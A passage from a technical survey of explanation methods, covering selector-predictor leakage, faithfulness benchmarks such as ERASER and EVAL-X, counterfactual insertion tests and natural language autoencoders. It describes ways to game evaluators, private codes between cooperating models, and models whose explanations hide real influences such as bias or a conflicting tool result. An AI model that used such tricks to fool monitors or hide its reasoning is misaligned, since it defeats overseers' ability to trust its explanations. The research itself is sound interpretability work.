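If the replacements are drawn from the conditional distribution of the missing features given the selected ones, the completed inputs have the same distribution as real data. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that the predictor then can't distinguish real values from replacements, and that leakage is impossible.

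Conditional distributions are hard to model, so in practice they draw each replacement from the feature's marginal distribution, meaning its values across the whole dataset, regardless of the other features. They argue that marginal draws are still much harder to exploit than a fixed blank, since the predictor would have to learn which feature values normally occur together before it could detect a replacement.

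Their argument for conditional draws is correct if the selection is the same for every input, but a selector chooses after reading the input. This leaves room for a weaker code. Suppose every review starts with a full stop or a comma, chosen at random, and the label is unrelated to it. In positive reviews, the selector keeps full stops and replaces commas. In negative reviews, it keeps commas and replaces full stops. Half of the replacements are full stops, so

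P(predictor receives a full stop | positive) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

P(predictor receives a full stop | negative) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A predictor can now guess the label correctly 75% of the time from a mark that originally carried no information about it. The mark is independent of everything else in the review, so conditional draws are the same as marginal draws here and can't prevent the leak.

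Random replacement makes codes inefficient but not impossible. This code carries 0.19 bits, whereas with a fixed blank it could carry the full bit. A majority vote over nine such marks would raise accuracy to 95%, but the selector would have to keep 4.5 marks on average. The penalty on selected features discourages that when selecting "pretty gross" would be enough. REAL-X's predictor wouldn't learn this code at all, because it trains on selections that are unrelated to the label.

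Ellinson and colleagues mention the same dependence when they test knockoffs, a kind of replacement value that preserves correlations better. The guarantee for knockoffs holds only for a fixed selection. Knockoffs didn't help in their tests either. On the third dataset with a switch feature, the share of important features found fell from 98% to 89%.

### Tests of Hide&Seek

On the artificial data, Hide&Seek worked very well. The table gives medians over 20 runs on the three datasets with a switch feature.

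| Method | Important features found | Selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99%, 97%, 98% | 4%, 3%, 4% |
| REAL-X | 98%, 88%, 91% | 15%, 9%, 4% |
| INVASE | 90%, 83%, 90% | 4%, 1%, 9% |

Hide&Seek identified the switch feature at a median rate of 100% on all three datasets. Ellinson and colleagues then made the features correlated, a condition under which marginal draws should be most vulnerable. The rate never fell below 99.4%, even at a correlation of 0.9. This is good evidence that the predictor didn't learn to spot replacements of the switch feature in these datasets.

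The credit-default data was harder. It describes 30,000 credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated. The researchers kept these real features but generated artificial labels, so they knew which features mattered. In the last three rows, the customer's age determines which of two rules produces the label. The scores are F1 scores for finding the important features.

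| Rule for the labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Second rule | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Third rule | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| First or second, depending on age | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| First or third, depending on age | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Second or third, depending on age | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE was nearly perfect when there was no switch feature and much worse when there was one, as the theory of leaks predicts. But apart from its poor score on the second rule, Hide&Seek also did worse with a switch feature, so part of the drop must have another cause. In the last three rows, between 28% and 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. The scores also combine all the features, so they don't show how often each method missed age.

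Hide&Seek and INVASE predicted actual defaults about equally well. On a measure of how well each method ranked customers by risk, where guessing scores 0.5, Hide&Seek scored 0.770, INVASE 0.771 and REAL-X 0.756. These scores don't measure the quality of the explanations, which can't be checked here because nobody knows which features truly matter.

### Making a code harder to establish

Several other methods keep the shared loss but disturb the training. Storek and colleagues replace some of the words in a rationale with random ones before the predictor receives them. They mostly replace words with low TF-IDF scores. A word's score is high if it is frequent in one document but rare in others. At a noise level of 20%, four words with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5 would have replacement chances of 33%, 27%, 20% and zero. A full stop would be among the words most likely to be replaced, so a generator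 that relies on it to communicate with the predictor would often fail. They turn the noise off after training.

They tested this on film reviews, using a version of A2R with BERT as the generator. Noise raised F1 against human annotations from 27.6 to 33.3 and accuracy from 82.4% to 87.9%. When they froze BERT's parameters in the generator, F1 rose only from 30.0 to 30.5. This fits the idea that noise mostly restrains generators that are powerful enough to develop a code. On FEVER, a dataset for checking factual claims, F1 rose from 36.7 to 39.5, but accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.2%.

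The method assumes that codes use unimportant words. A code made of distinctive words, such as unusual colors, would mostly survive. The first-word, last-word code would also survive, because replacing a word with a random one doesn't change its position. Noise can also remove good evidence. The trained system sometimes left out common words such as "film" that annotators had included.

*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains several generators with one predictor. The generators start from different random parameters, and the predictor must work with all their selections. After training, only the first generator stays in use. The paper's theory assumes that each generator starts out selecting real evidence with a probability above one half, and that the predictor follows the majority. If that probability is 60%, the risk that the predictor learns the wrong pattern is 40% with one generator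 and 27% with nine. The benefit depends on the probability being above one half, because at 40%, nine generators would raise the risk from 60% to 73%.

Using several generators does produce more varied rationales, as the MGR paper also argues, but variety doesn't make a rationale informative, and the generators can still converge on the same code. The paper reports that MGR improves F1 by up to 20.9% over earlier methods.

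MGR uses unequal learning rates to keep the generators different for longer. The second generator learns at twice the rate of the first, the third at three times the rate, and so on. Switching from equal to unequal rates raised F1 on beer reviews from 81.5 to 83.7 for appearance, from 74.9 to 76.5 for aroma and from 57.2 to 66.6 for palate.

Another design, FR, gives the generator and the predictor a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The generator reads whole reviews, so the shared encoder also learns from words outside the rationale, and the predictor depends less on early, poor selections. Adding the attacker from Liu, Niu and colleagues still improved FR, which suggests that sharing an encoder leaves some misleading patterns in place.

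Using several generators, unequal learning rates or a shared encoder does not remove the reward for a private code. If both models use the first-word, last-word code, the prediction loss is still zero. These changes can make the models less likely to learn such a code, but only experiments can show by how much.

### What the stronger remedies cost

REAL-X offers the strongest protection, but its predictor must work with any subset of the features. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, which is manageable. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, and keeping each with a probability of one half during training leaves 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A selection of 50 pixels is more than 24 standard deviations below that average, so the predictor will almost never have trained on one that small. Ellinson and colleagues think this mismatch explains why REAL-X predicts less well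 when it selects few features. Keeping fewer pixels during training would help with small selections, but someone would have to know the right size in advance.

Hide&Seek avoids this because its predictor trains on the selector's own output. It is also faster, taking 5 seconds for one run on the artificial data, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE, although Hide&Seek's networks were much smaller. Its advantage shrank when the researchers added 89 irrelevant features to the original 11. On the three datasets with a switch feature, its F1 scores were 66, 77 and 70, while REAL-X scored 68 on each and INVASE reached 84 on the third.

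Lower accuracy with a method's own predictor doesn't always mean worse selections. On the first artificial dataset, INVASE's own predictor was right 71.3% of the time and REAL-X's 70.1%. But the independent evaluator was right 66.8% of the time with INVASE's selections and 68.6% with REAL-X's. INVASE's higher accuracy had depended on a predictor trained to interpret its selections, which doesn't help a human reader.

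## Testing explanations that select or state reasons for a prediction

High accuracy from a method's own predictor is weak evidence that its explanations are good, so researchers test the explanations separately. The most common test compares the words the method selects with words that people marked.

### Overlap with words that people marked

Suppose an annotator marks eight words in the swamp-water review: "really cloudy", "pretty gross", "no head" and "no lacing". A generator selects five words: "pretty gross", "no lacing" and "yellow". Four of its five words are among the eight, so

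precision = 4/5 = 0.80

recall = 4/8 = 0.50

F1 = 2 · 0.80 · 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62

The calculation compares two sets of words without using the model, so it measures plausibility. For the classifier that rates beers by counting commas, an explainer that highlights "pretty gross" and "no lacing" gets a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, although the classifier ignored those words. An explainer that highlights the five commas, which is the faithful explanation, gets an F1 of zero.

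Even people don't score 1 on this test. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets that include human-marked rationales into a benchmark, and measured how closely individual annotators matched the majority. The annotators' F1 was 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A model that scores 0.6 on BoolQ is therefore doing about as well as a person.

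Overlap with human marks can also be evidence about the data. Liu and colleagues describe rationalization as explaining the connection between a text and its label, not the output of a particular model. For that aim, human marks are a reasonable standard as long as the annotators can recognize the evidence and mark all of it. Most English speakers can recognize "pretty gross" as a complaint, but their marks on a chest X-ray would be of very little use.

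Annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. If an annotator marks only "pretty gross" and the generator selects only "no lacing", F1 is zero even though both phrases are evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more exhaustive marks for parts of several datasets.

Training a generator on words that people marked makes the score even harder to interpret. When DeYoung and colleagues did this with the 2016 design, on a task about how two sentences relate, F1 for the marked words rose from 0.38 to 0.69, while the score for predicting the label rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. The generator had learned to highlight words more like a person, but this doesn't show that the predictor had started to use those words as a person would.

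### Removing the highlighted words

To test faithfulness to a classifier, ERASER changes the classifier's input and measures its confidence. Let m be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicted from the full text. The two scores are

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(rationale alone)

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a review is negative. Its confidence falls to 60% without the highlighted words, and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.30, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the words lowered the classifier's confidence substantially. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is also good, because it means the classifier lost little confidence when it saw only those words.

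Some explanation methods rank all the words by importance instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues compute each score for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the five values. The table gives their results for one classifier of film reviews. LIME queries the classifier with altered versions of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. A ranking score measures agreement with human marks, and 1 is perfect agreement.

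| Ranking method | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people. LIME agreed with people hardly better than a random order did, but it had the best scores on the other two measures, which shows how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. However, LIME has an advantage on those two measures because it finds important words by removing words and observing the classifier, which is almost the same as the test.

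Comprehensiveness can also be low for a faithful explanation. If the classifier uses both "pretty gross" and "no lacing", and either alone would be enough for the prediction, removing one barely changes its confidence.

DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply these scores to the generator-predictor pairs in their benchmark, because they considered such pairs faithful by construction. For these pairs, they reported only prediction scores and overlap with human marks. The first-word, last-word code could well get perfect scores on both sufficiency (zero) and comprehensiveness (1). The predictor gives "negative" a probability of 1 when it receives "really" in the first position, so sufficiency is zero. If the first word of the review is then blanked out, the input has a word at the end and none at the start. The predictor may well treat this as the code for "positive", in which case comprehensiveness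 would be 1.

The result changes if the leftover words go to the generator as a new review. The generator finds all the complaints and keeps the first remaining word, and the predictor outputs "negative" again, so comprehensiveness is zero. The test can therefore expose this code only if it is run on the generator and predictor together.

### Fragments that the classifier never trained on

Confidence may fall when words are removed because those words were important, or because the classifier responds unpredictably to fragments, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out. ERASER's scores can't be used to tell which of these caused the fall.

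Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that someone can exploit this to get almost any score. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.) They trained a detector to tell complete texts, rationales and leftover words apart, and put it in front of an ordinary classifier. The combined system follows three rules:

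1. If the input is a complete text, use the original classifier.
2. If the input is a rationale for some label, give that label a probability of 1.
3. If the input is what remains after removing a rationale for some label, give that label a probability of 0.

In the earlier example, confidence stays at 90% with the full review but becomes 0% without the highlighted words and 100% with only those words. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.30 to 0.90, and sufficiency improves from 0.05 to −0.10. As long as the detector recognizes complete texts, the system's predictions and explanations for them do not change.

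A combined score makes the effect clearer. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the confidence on the full text and leaves

combined score = m(rationale alone) − m(text without the rationale)

which can't exceed 1. The table shows the results on film reviews, with 10% of the words highlighted. Integrated gradients is another way of scoring words by gradients.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with detector | Combined score, original | Combined score, with detector |
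|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the detector, random words got a combined score twice LIME's original score. The paper reports the same figures for random words on BoolQ, so one set is probably a mistake, but the other methods' scores rose just as clearly. The detector was right about 85% to 94% of the time on film reviews, so the combined scores stayed below 1.

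The scores can still be useful for comparing explanation methods on one classifier that nobody has modified, because the detector changes the classifier, not the highlights. But a high score is poor evidence about a system whose developers were trying to get one. It is also poor evidence if training rewards the score directly, since the classifier could then learn to treat fragments differently without anyone intending it.

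Hsia and colleagues also discuss two attempts to solve the problem of unusual inputs. One is to train a new classifier on texts with the important words removed, so that these inputs are no longer unusual, but the new classifier is not the one that needed explaining. The other is to add randomly masked texts to the original training data, which avoids the need for a second classifier but requires control over how the classifier is trained.

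### An evaluator trained on random subsets

The independent evaluator that exposed the one-pixel code is called EVAL-X. Like REAL-X's predictor, it trains on random subsets of the input. Jethani and colleagues substitute it for a method's own predictor and measure how much accuracy falls. EVAL-X tests the selections, unlike the attack success rate reported by Liu and colleagues, which tests the predictor.

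The joint methods' accuracy fell sharply on the chest X-rays, as it had on the handwritten digits. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | At least 73% | 52.3% |
| Joint control | 74.3% | 51.7% |

A model given whole X-rays was right 78.0% of the time. The three methods' own predictors did nearly as well using only the parts of each X-ray that the methods selected. EVAL-X was far less accurate on the same selections, and with only 300 test images, none of its three results is clearly better than guessing.

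EVAL-X is much less sensitive to a missing switch feature. On the three artificial datasets, INVASE left out the switch feature, feature 11, for more than half of the inputs, but its accuracy was only 1.8 to 4.5 points lower under EVAL-X than with its own predictor. L2X also left the feature out often, and on two of the datasets its accuracy was slightly higher under EVAL-X. A small fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation is complete, although a large fall is strong evidence that the selection encodes the prediction.

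The test also depends on how well EVAL-X has learned. In theory, it learns the true probability of each label given any subset of features. To check this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each subset and found that EVAL-X gave similar results.

Hsia and colleagues found two methods that evade detection by EVAL-X, again using film reviews. Both start from a classifier's prediction and then choose words without querying the classifier further. The researchers counted a fall of more than 10% as detection.

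One approach picks the words most typical of the predicted label. For each word it computes

ratio = frequency under the predicted label / frequency under other labels

and it selects the words with the highest ratios. A full stop has a ratio of about 1 and would rarely be chosen, while a word that occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones has a ratio of 6. The classifier was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X reached 61.5% with one selected word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100, so selections of ten or more words passed.

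Hsia and colleagues count this as encoding the prediction, since the words depend only on the predicted label and the text. That seems a slightly unfair criticism of EVAL-X. The selected words are evidence for the label, and a person who read them would learn something true about reviews. But they can't show why the classifier made its prediction, because any classifier that gave the same answer would get the same words, even one that counts commas. EVAL-X wasn't designed to detect this problem. It tests whether an explanation is faithful to the data, so passing it is no evidence that the explanation is faithful to a classifier.

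The other approach is a more serious problem. Someone with access to EVAL-X can try the words of a review one by one until EVAL-X outputs the desired label. A single word is then enough to match the classifier's accuracy, even if EVAL-X responds to that word by mistake. To test the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and took a majority vote. With 50 selected words, EVAL-X reached 83.0% accuracy, just within the 10% limit. Whoever produces the explanations therefore must not have access to the evaluator, and keeping its parameters secret may not be enough if others can train a close copy.

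### Predicting a model's answer from its written reasons

When a language model answers a question and writes out its reasons in the same reply, there is no mask to inspect and no separate predictor. Removing words from the question doesn't test whether the reasons are true.

One option is to test simulatability, which is whether the reasons help an observer predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. The observer predicts the answer first from the input alone, then from the input and the explanation together, and the score is the gain in accuracy. Treviso and Martins based their communication game on this kind of test, but their observer, called the layperson, receives little or none of the input besides the explanation.

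An explanation can raise the score just by revealing the answer. For example, almost any observer who read "This review is negative because it expresses a negative opinion" would answer correctly but learn nothing about the model.

In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They use a trained model as the observer and also have it predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking the answer. They compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then give the two gains equal weight in the average, regardless of group size.

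In an invented example, two systems each explain 100 answers. In every group, the observer is right 60% of the time when given only the input.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Observer's accuracy with them | 100% | 100% |
| Non-leaking explanations | 20 | 80 |
| Observer's accuracy with them | 60% | 75% |
| Ordinary gain | 32 points | 20 points |
| Leakage-adjusted gain | 20 points | 27.5 points |

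System A has the higher ordinary gain because most of its explanations reveal the answer. Its other explanations don't help. The adjustment puts system B ahead.

An explanation can leak the answer because it gives a good reason for it, as "The reviewer calls the beer gross" does. So averaging makes more sense than throwing out every explanation that leaks, but it still gives system A 20 points for explanations that may contain only the answer. And if nearly all the explanations leak, half of the score depends on the few that don't.

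Simulatability measures self-consistency at best, so it can't detect a plausible but unfaithful explanation that happens to fit the answers. For example, if the comma-counting classifier came with explanations about gross-looking beer, an observer could often use them to predict its ratings correctly.

### Inserting a word

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the counterfactual insertion test. An explanation fails the test if it doesn't mention an inserted word that changed the model's answer.

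*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight language model. The input described an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the task was to judge whether this implied that the man was outdoors. The model assigned 99.8% confidence to the answer that the description left this open. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% confidence to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the building's color.

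The score is a simple fraction:

score = insertions that changed the answer and appear in the explanation / insertions that changed the answer

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 20 of those 50. The score is 40%. Explanations that repeat the whole input would mention all 50 and score 100%, because the formula doesn't count mentions of the 950 words that made no difference.

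Siegel and colleagues prove this by showing that a model can score 1 on any dataset even if its mentions of a word are statistically independent of whether the word mattered. Their example is a model that answers at random and repeats its input as the explanation. The explanation therefore contains every inserted word, including every word that happened to coincide with a changed answer.

In 2024, the same researchers had proposed a different score, the correlation between how much an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions the word. If mentions are independent of impact, the expected correlation is zero with enough data. If a model's explanations always repeat the whole input, the correlation is undefined because the mentions never vary. In 2025 they simplified the score by recording only whether the answer changed, so the test also works for models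 that don't reveal their probabilities. Across all their experiments, the simplified score accounted for 92% of the variation in the 2024 score, compared with 9% for the original fraction.

### Long and short explanations

Correlation has its own weakness, which is that it depends on how many of the inserted words matter. Let T be the share of important insertions that the explanations mention, F the share of unimportant ones that they mention, and k the number of important insertions divided by the number of unimportant ones. The simplified correlation is

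√k · (T − F) / √[(Tk + F) · ((1 − T)k + 1 − F)]

The table applies this to a made-up model that gives either concise or comprehensive explanations. On one real dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

| Explanations | T | F | Correlation if 50% of insertions matter | Correlation if 1.4% matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Comprehensive | 80% | 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 |

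The comprehensive explanations score better when half of the insertions matter and worse when few do, although the model behaves the same in both cases. Siegel and colleagues observed this advantage for short explanations in practice, where instructing Qwen2.5-72B to be concise raised the measured correlation.

To solve this, they ask each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot T against F for each level and calculate the area under the outline of the points. In the made-up example, the two levels give an area of 0.74. A model whose mentions carry no information, such as one that repeats everything, scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The score doesn't depend on how rare the important insertions are.

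This prevents a model from gaming the score with explanations that contain no information about what mattered, but it doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. All the inserted words are adjectives or adverbs, so a model could learn to report those carefully and neglect everything else. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on both such a score and human approval might be faithful except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

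### Results for large language models

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, using 20,000 inserted words on each of three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the models had to decide how two sentences relate, answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, or find the sentence that violates common sense. Random insertions often make a sentence absurd, so the researchers kept only the 5% that a language model judged most natural.

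Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. All the scores also rose with task accuracy, and the area measure correlated most closely with it. Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect. It helped on the questions about everyday knowledge, but on the sentence pairs, models that had only learned to continue text did better. Much of this difference seems to come from explanation length, since these models imitated the length of the human explanations in their prompts.

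These results are not enough to conclude that explanations will become faithful without deliberate effort as models improve. On these tasks, the sensible reason is usually also the one that leads to the right answer. A capable model that had only learned to write what people find convincing would therefore often describe its own reasons correctly, as Siegel and colleagues point out. The tasks also give a model no incentive to hide anything. The newest models in the study are from early 2025, so it can't show whether the trend continued in the much stronger models of 2026.

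Decisions that may involve discrimination are a harder case. Siegel and colleagues describe another study that gave eight leading models pairs of inputs about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found that gender, race and religion influenced the models, but their explanations didn't mention this. Less expected influences included fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

The test's check for mentions is also crude. It searches the explanation for the inserted word or a form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts a sentence that calls the word irrelevant as a mention. The test can also miss a word that matters. If the input already contains a strong enough reason for the answer, inserting a second one won't change the answer, even if the model would have relied on the second reason had it been the only one.

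The table compares how the tests respond to three kinds of bad explanation.

| Test | Private code in punctuation or position | Sensible reasons that the model didn't use | Repeating the whole input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human marks | Usually detects it, because people rarely mark such words | Misses it | Detects it through low precision |
| ERASER scores | Can miss it if only the predictor receives the leftover words | Can detect it if nobody has tuned the model for the test | Misses it unless the length is fixed |
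| EVAL-X | Detects it unless the code was chosen to fool EVAL-X | Misses it if the reasons are evidence for the label | Misses it unless the length is fixed |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | Counts it as leaking if the observer can read the code | Misses it if the reasons fit the answers | Detects it, because the observer already has the input |
| Insertion test, original fraction | Detects it only when an unmentioned insertion changes the answer | Detects it only when an unmentioned insertion changes the answer | Misses it and gives a perfect score |
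| Insertion test, area measure | Detects it if mentions don't track which insertions matter | Detects it if mentions don't track which insertions matter | Detects it and gives the minimum score of 0.5 |

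## Describing a model's activations in words by reconstructing them

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but it computes the answer from long lists of numbers that nobody can read. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained two models to cooperate in putting these numbers into English. The first model describes the numbers, and the second must use the description to recover the numbers rather than a label.

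A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it carries a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation here is the vector for one token after one layer. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", for instance, the activation might hold information about the topic, the rhyme and the likely next words.

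*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a verbalizer to turn an activation into a short text and a reconstructor to turn the text back into the activation. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder because an autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The verbalizer is the generator and the reconstructor is the predictor. Both train to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and there is no opponent. Nobody needs to know beforehand what an activation means, because the training target is the activation itself.

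### From an activation to text and back

The model under study, called the target model, stays unchanged throughout. One round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token. In most experiments they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model with further training, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, the activation replaces the vector that would normally represent a word.
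3. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, with a limit of about 500 tokens in total.
4. The reconstructor reads only this text. It is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer from which h came. A learned map turns its vector at the last token into an estimate ĥ.

The loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

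The researchers scale all activations to length 1 first, so only their direction matters. To make the loss easier to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.28, 0.96) for the second, the squared errors are 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 and 0.28² + 0.04² = 0.08, which average 0.24. The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52.

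The calculation compares the original vectors with their reconstructions and doesn't use the description itself, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

### How the two halves train

Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to predict the original activation from a description. Each step adjusts the reconstructor's parameters to reduce the squared error.

The verbalizer can't train this way because it samples words, which blocks the gradient just as choosing a mask does. Instead, it trains by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as the reward. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and training compares them with each other. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3. Training makes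 the first description more likely and the last less likely, and does not push the middle two either way. The group average serves as a baseline, which reduces noise in the policy gradient. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, with groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of training.

Both updates use the same batch. Within a step, the verbalizer is trained with the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. Over many steps, though, the two adapt to each other, so they could develop a private code.

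### Why the text could be unreadable or false

If the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the loss would stay the same, as with the two punctuation codes in the signalling game. There is also far more room for a code here than in a rationale, since a text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 8,300 bits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, adds that the loss compares each reconstruction with a single target, so a description never has to rule anything out.

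Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that training could go wrong in two ways. The verbalizer could write in a private code, which they call steganography, or it could copy the original text. Copying would work because the reconstructor is made from the target model's own early layers, so it could process the copied text again and arrive at nearly the same activation. The description would be readable and true, but it would tell people only what they could already see in the text. The verbalizer can't copy a whole text here because the training texts are longer than the descriptions are allowed to be, but some descriptions do quote whole sentences.

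The descriptions stay in English mostly because of where training starts. An untrained copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense when given one. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

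In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. This is probably the clearest evidence that good reconstruction doesn't need readable text.

A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start. The penalty would be high for an unusual string of symbols, even if the string helped the reconstructor.

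Neither measure rewards truth. A fluent false sentence can be as probable under the warm-start model as a fluent true one. Claude Opus 4.5 receives the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### Better reconstruction and more informative text

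After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the autoencoders the paper evaluates. The FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last. The reconstructor gets much more information from the text after joint training than it did from the summaries, but the FVE doesn't measure what a person can learn from the text.

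To test that, the researchers built five evaluations in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation or gender implied by the conversation. A grader checked whether the description revealed it. Results improved during training for all three Claude models studied (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so it had already reached nearly all of its final performance after the warm start.

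These evaluations support the claim that training makes the descriptions more informative. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model that read the original text would do well on all five tasks, so the evaluations don't show that the descriptions are needed. Across models, a higher FVE also doesn't necessarily mean better results. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but the best results on four of the five evaluations.

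The researchers looked for private codes by rewriting the descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing, shuffling the passages and translating them into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Summarizing the descriptions in two or three sentences lowered it a lot, but also removed information that a reader could have used. The small drops are good evidence against a code in word order, punctuation or odd phrasing, but weaker evidence against the swap of "rabbit" and "mouse", which could easily survive a translation into French.

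Meanwhile, the writing got steadily worse, perhaps partly because the researchers applied a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. In informal tests without the logarithm, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

### Malformed training data

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the only obvious cue was the word "vodka", but the descriptions presented the user as someone whose real first language was Russian even before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different answer language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

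The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found such examples.

This case study seems the most convincing because the confirmation came from outside the autoencoder. It supports using descriptions to generate hypotheses, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence in them was accurate. A vaguely correct theme ("this user is really Russian") was enough to start the search.

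In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, a separate method that estimates which internal features affected an output, supported this.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

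The researchers also tested whether the descriptions have a causal connection to what the model does. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

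Δ = activation from edited text − activation from original text

They then added this direction to the real activation at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

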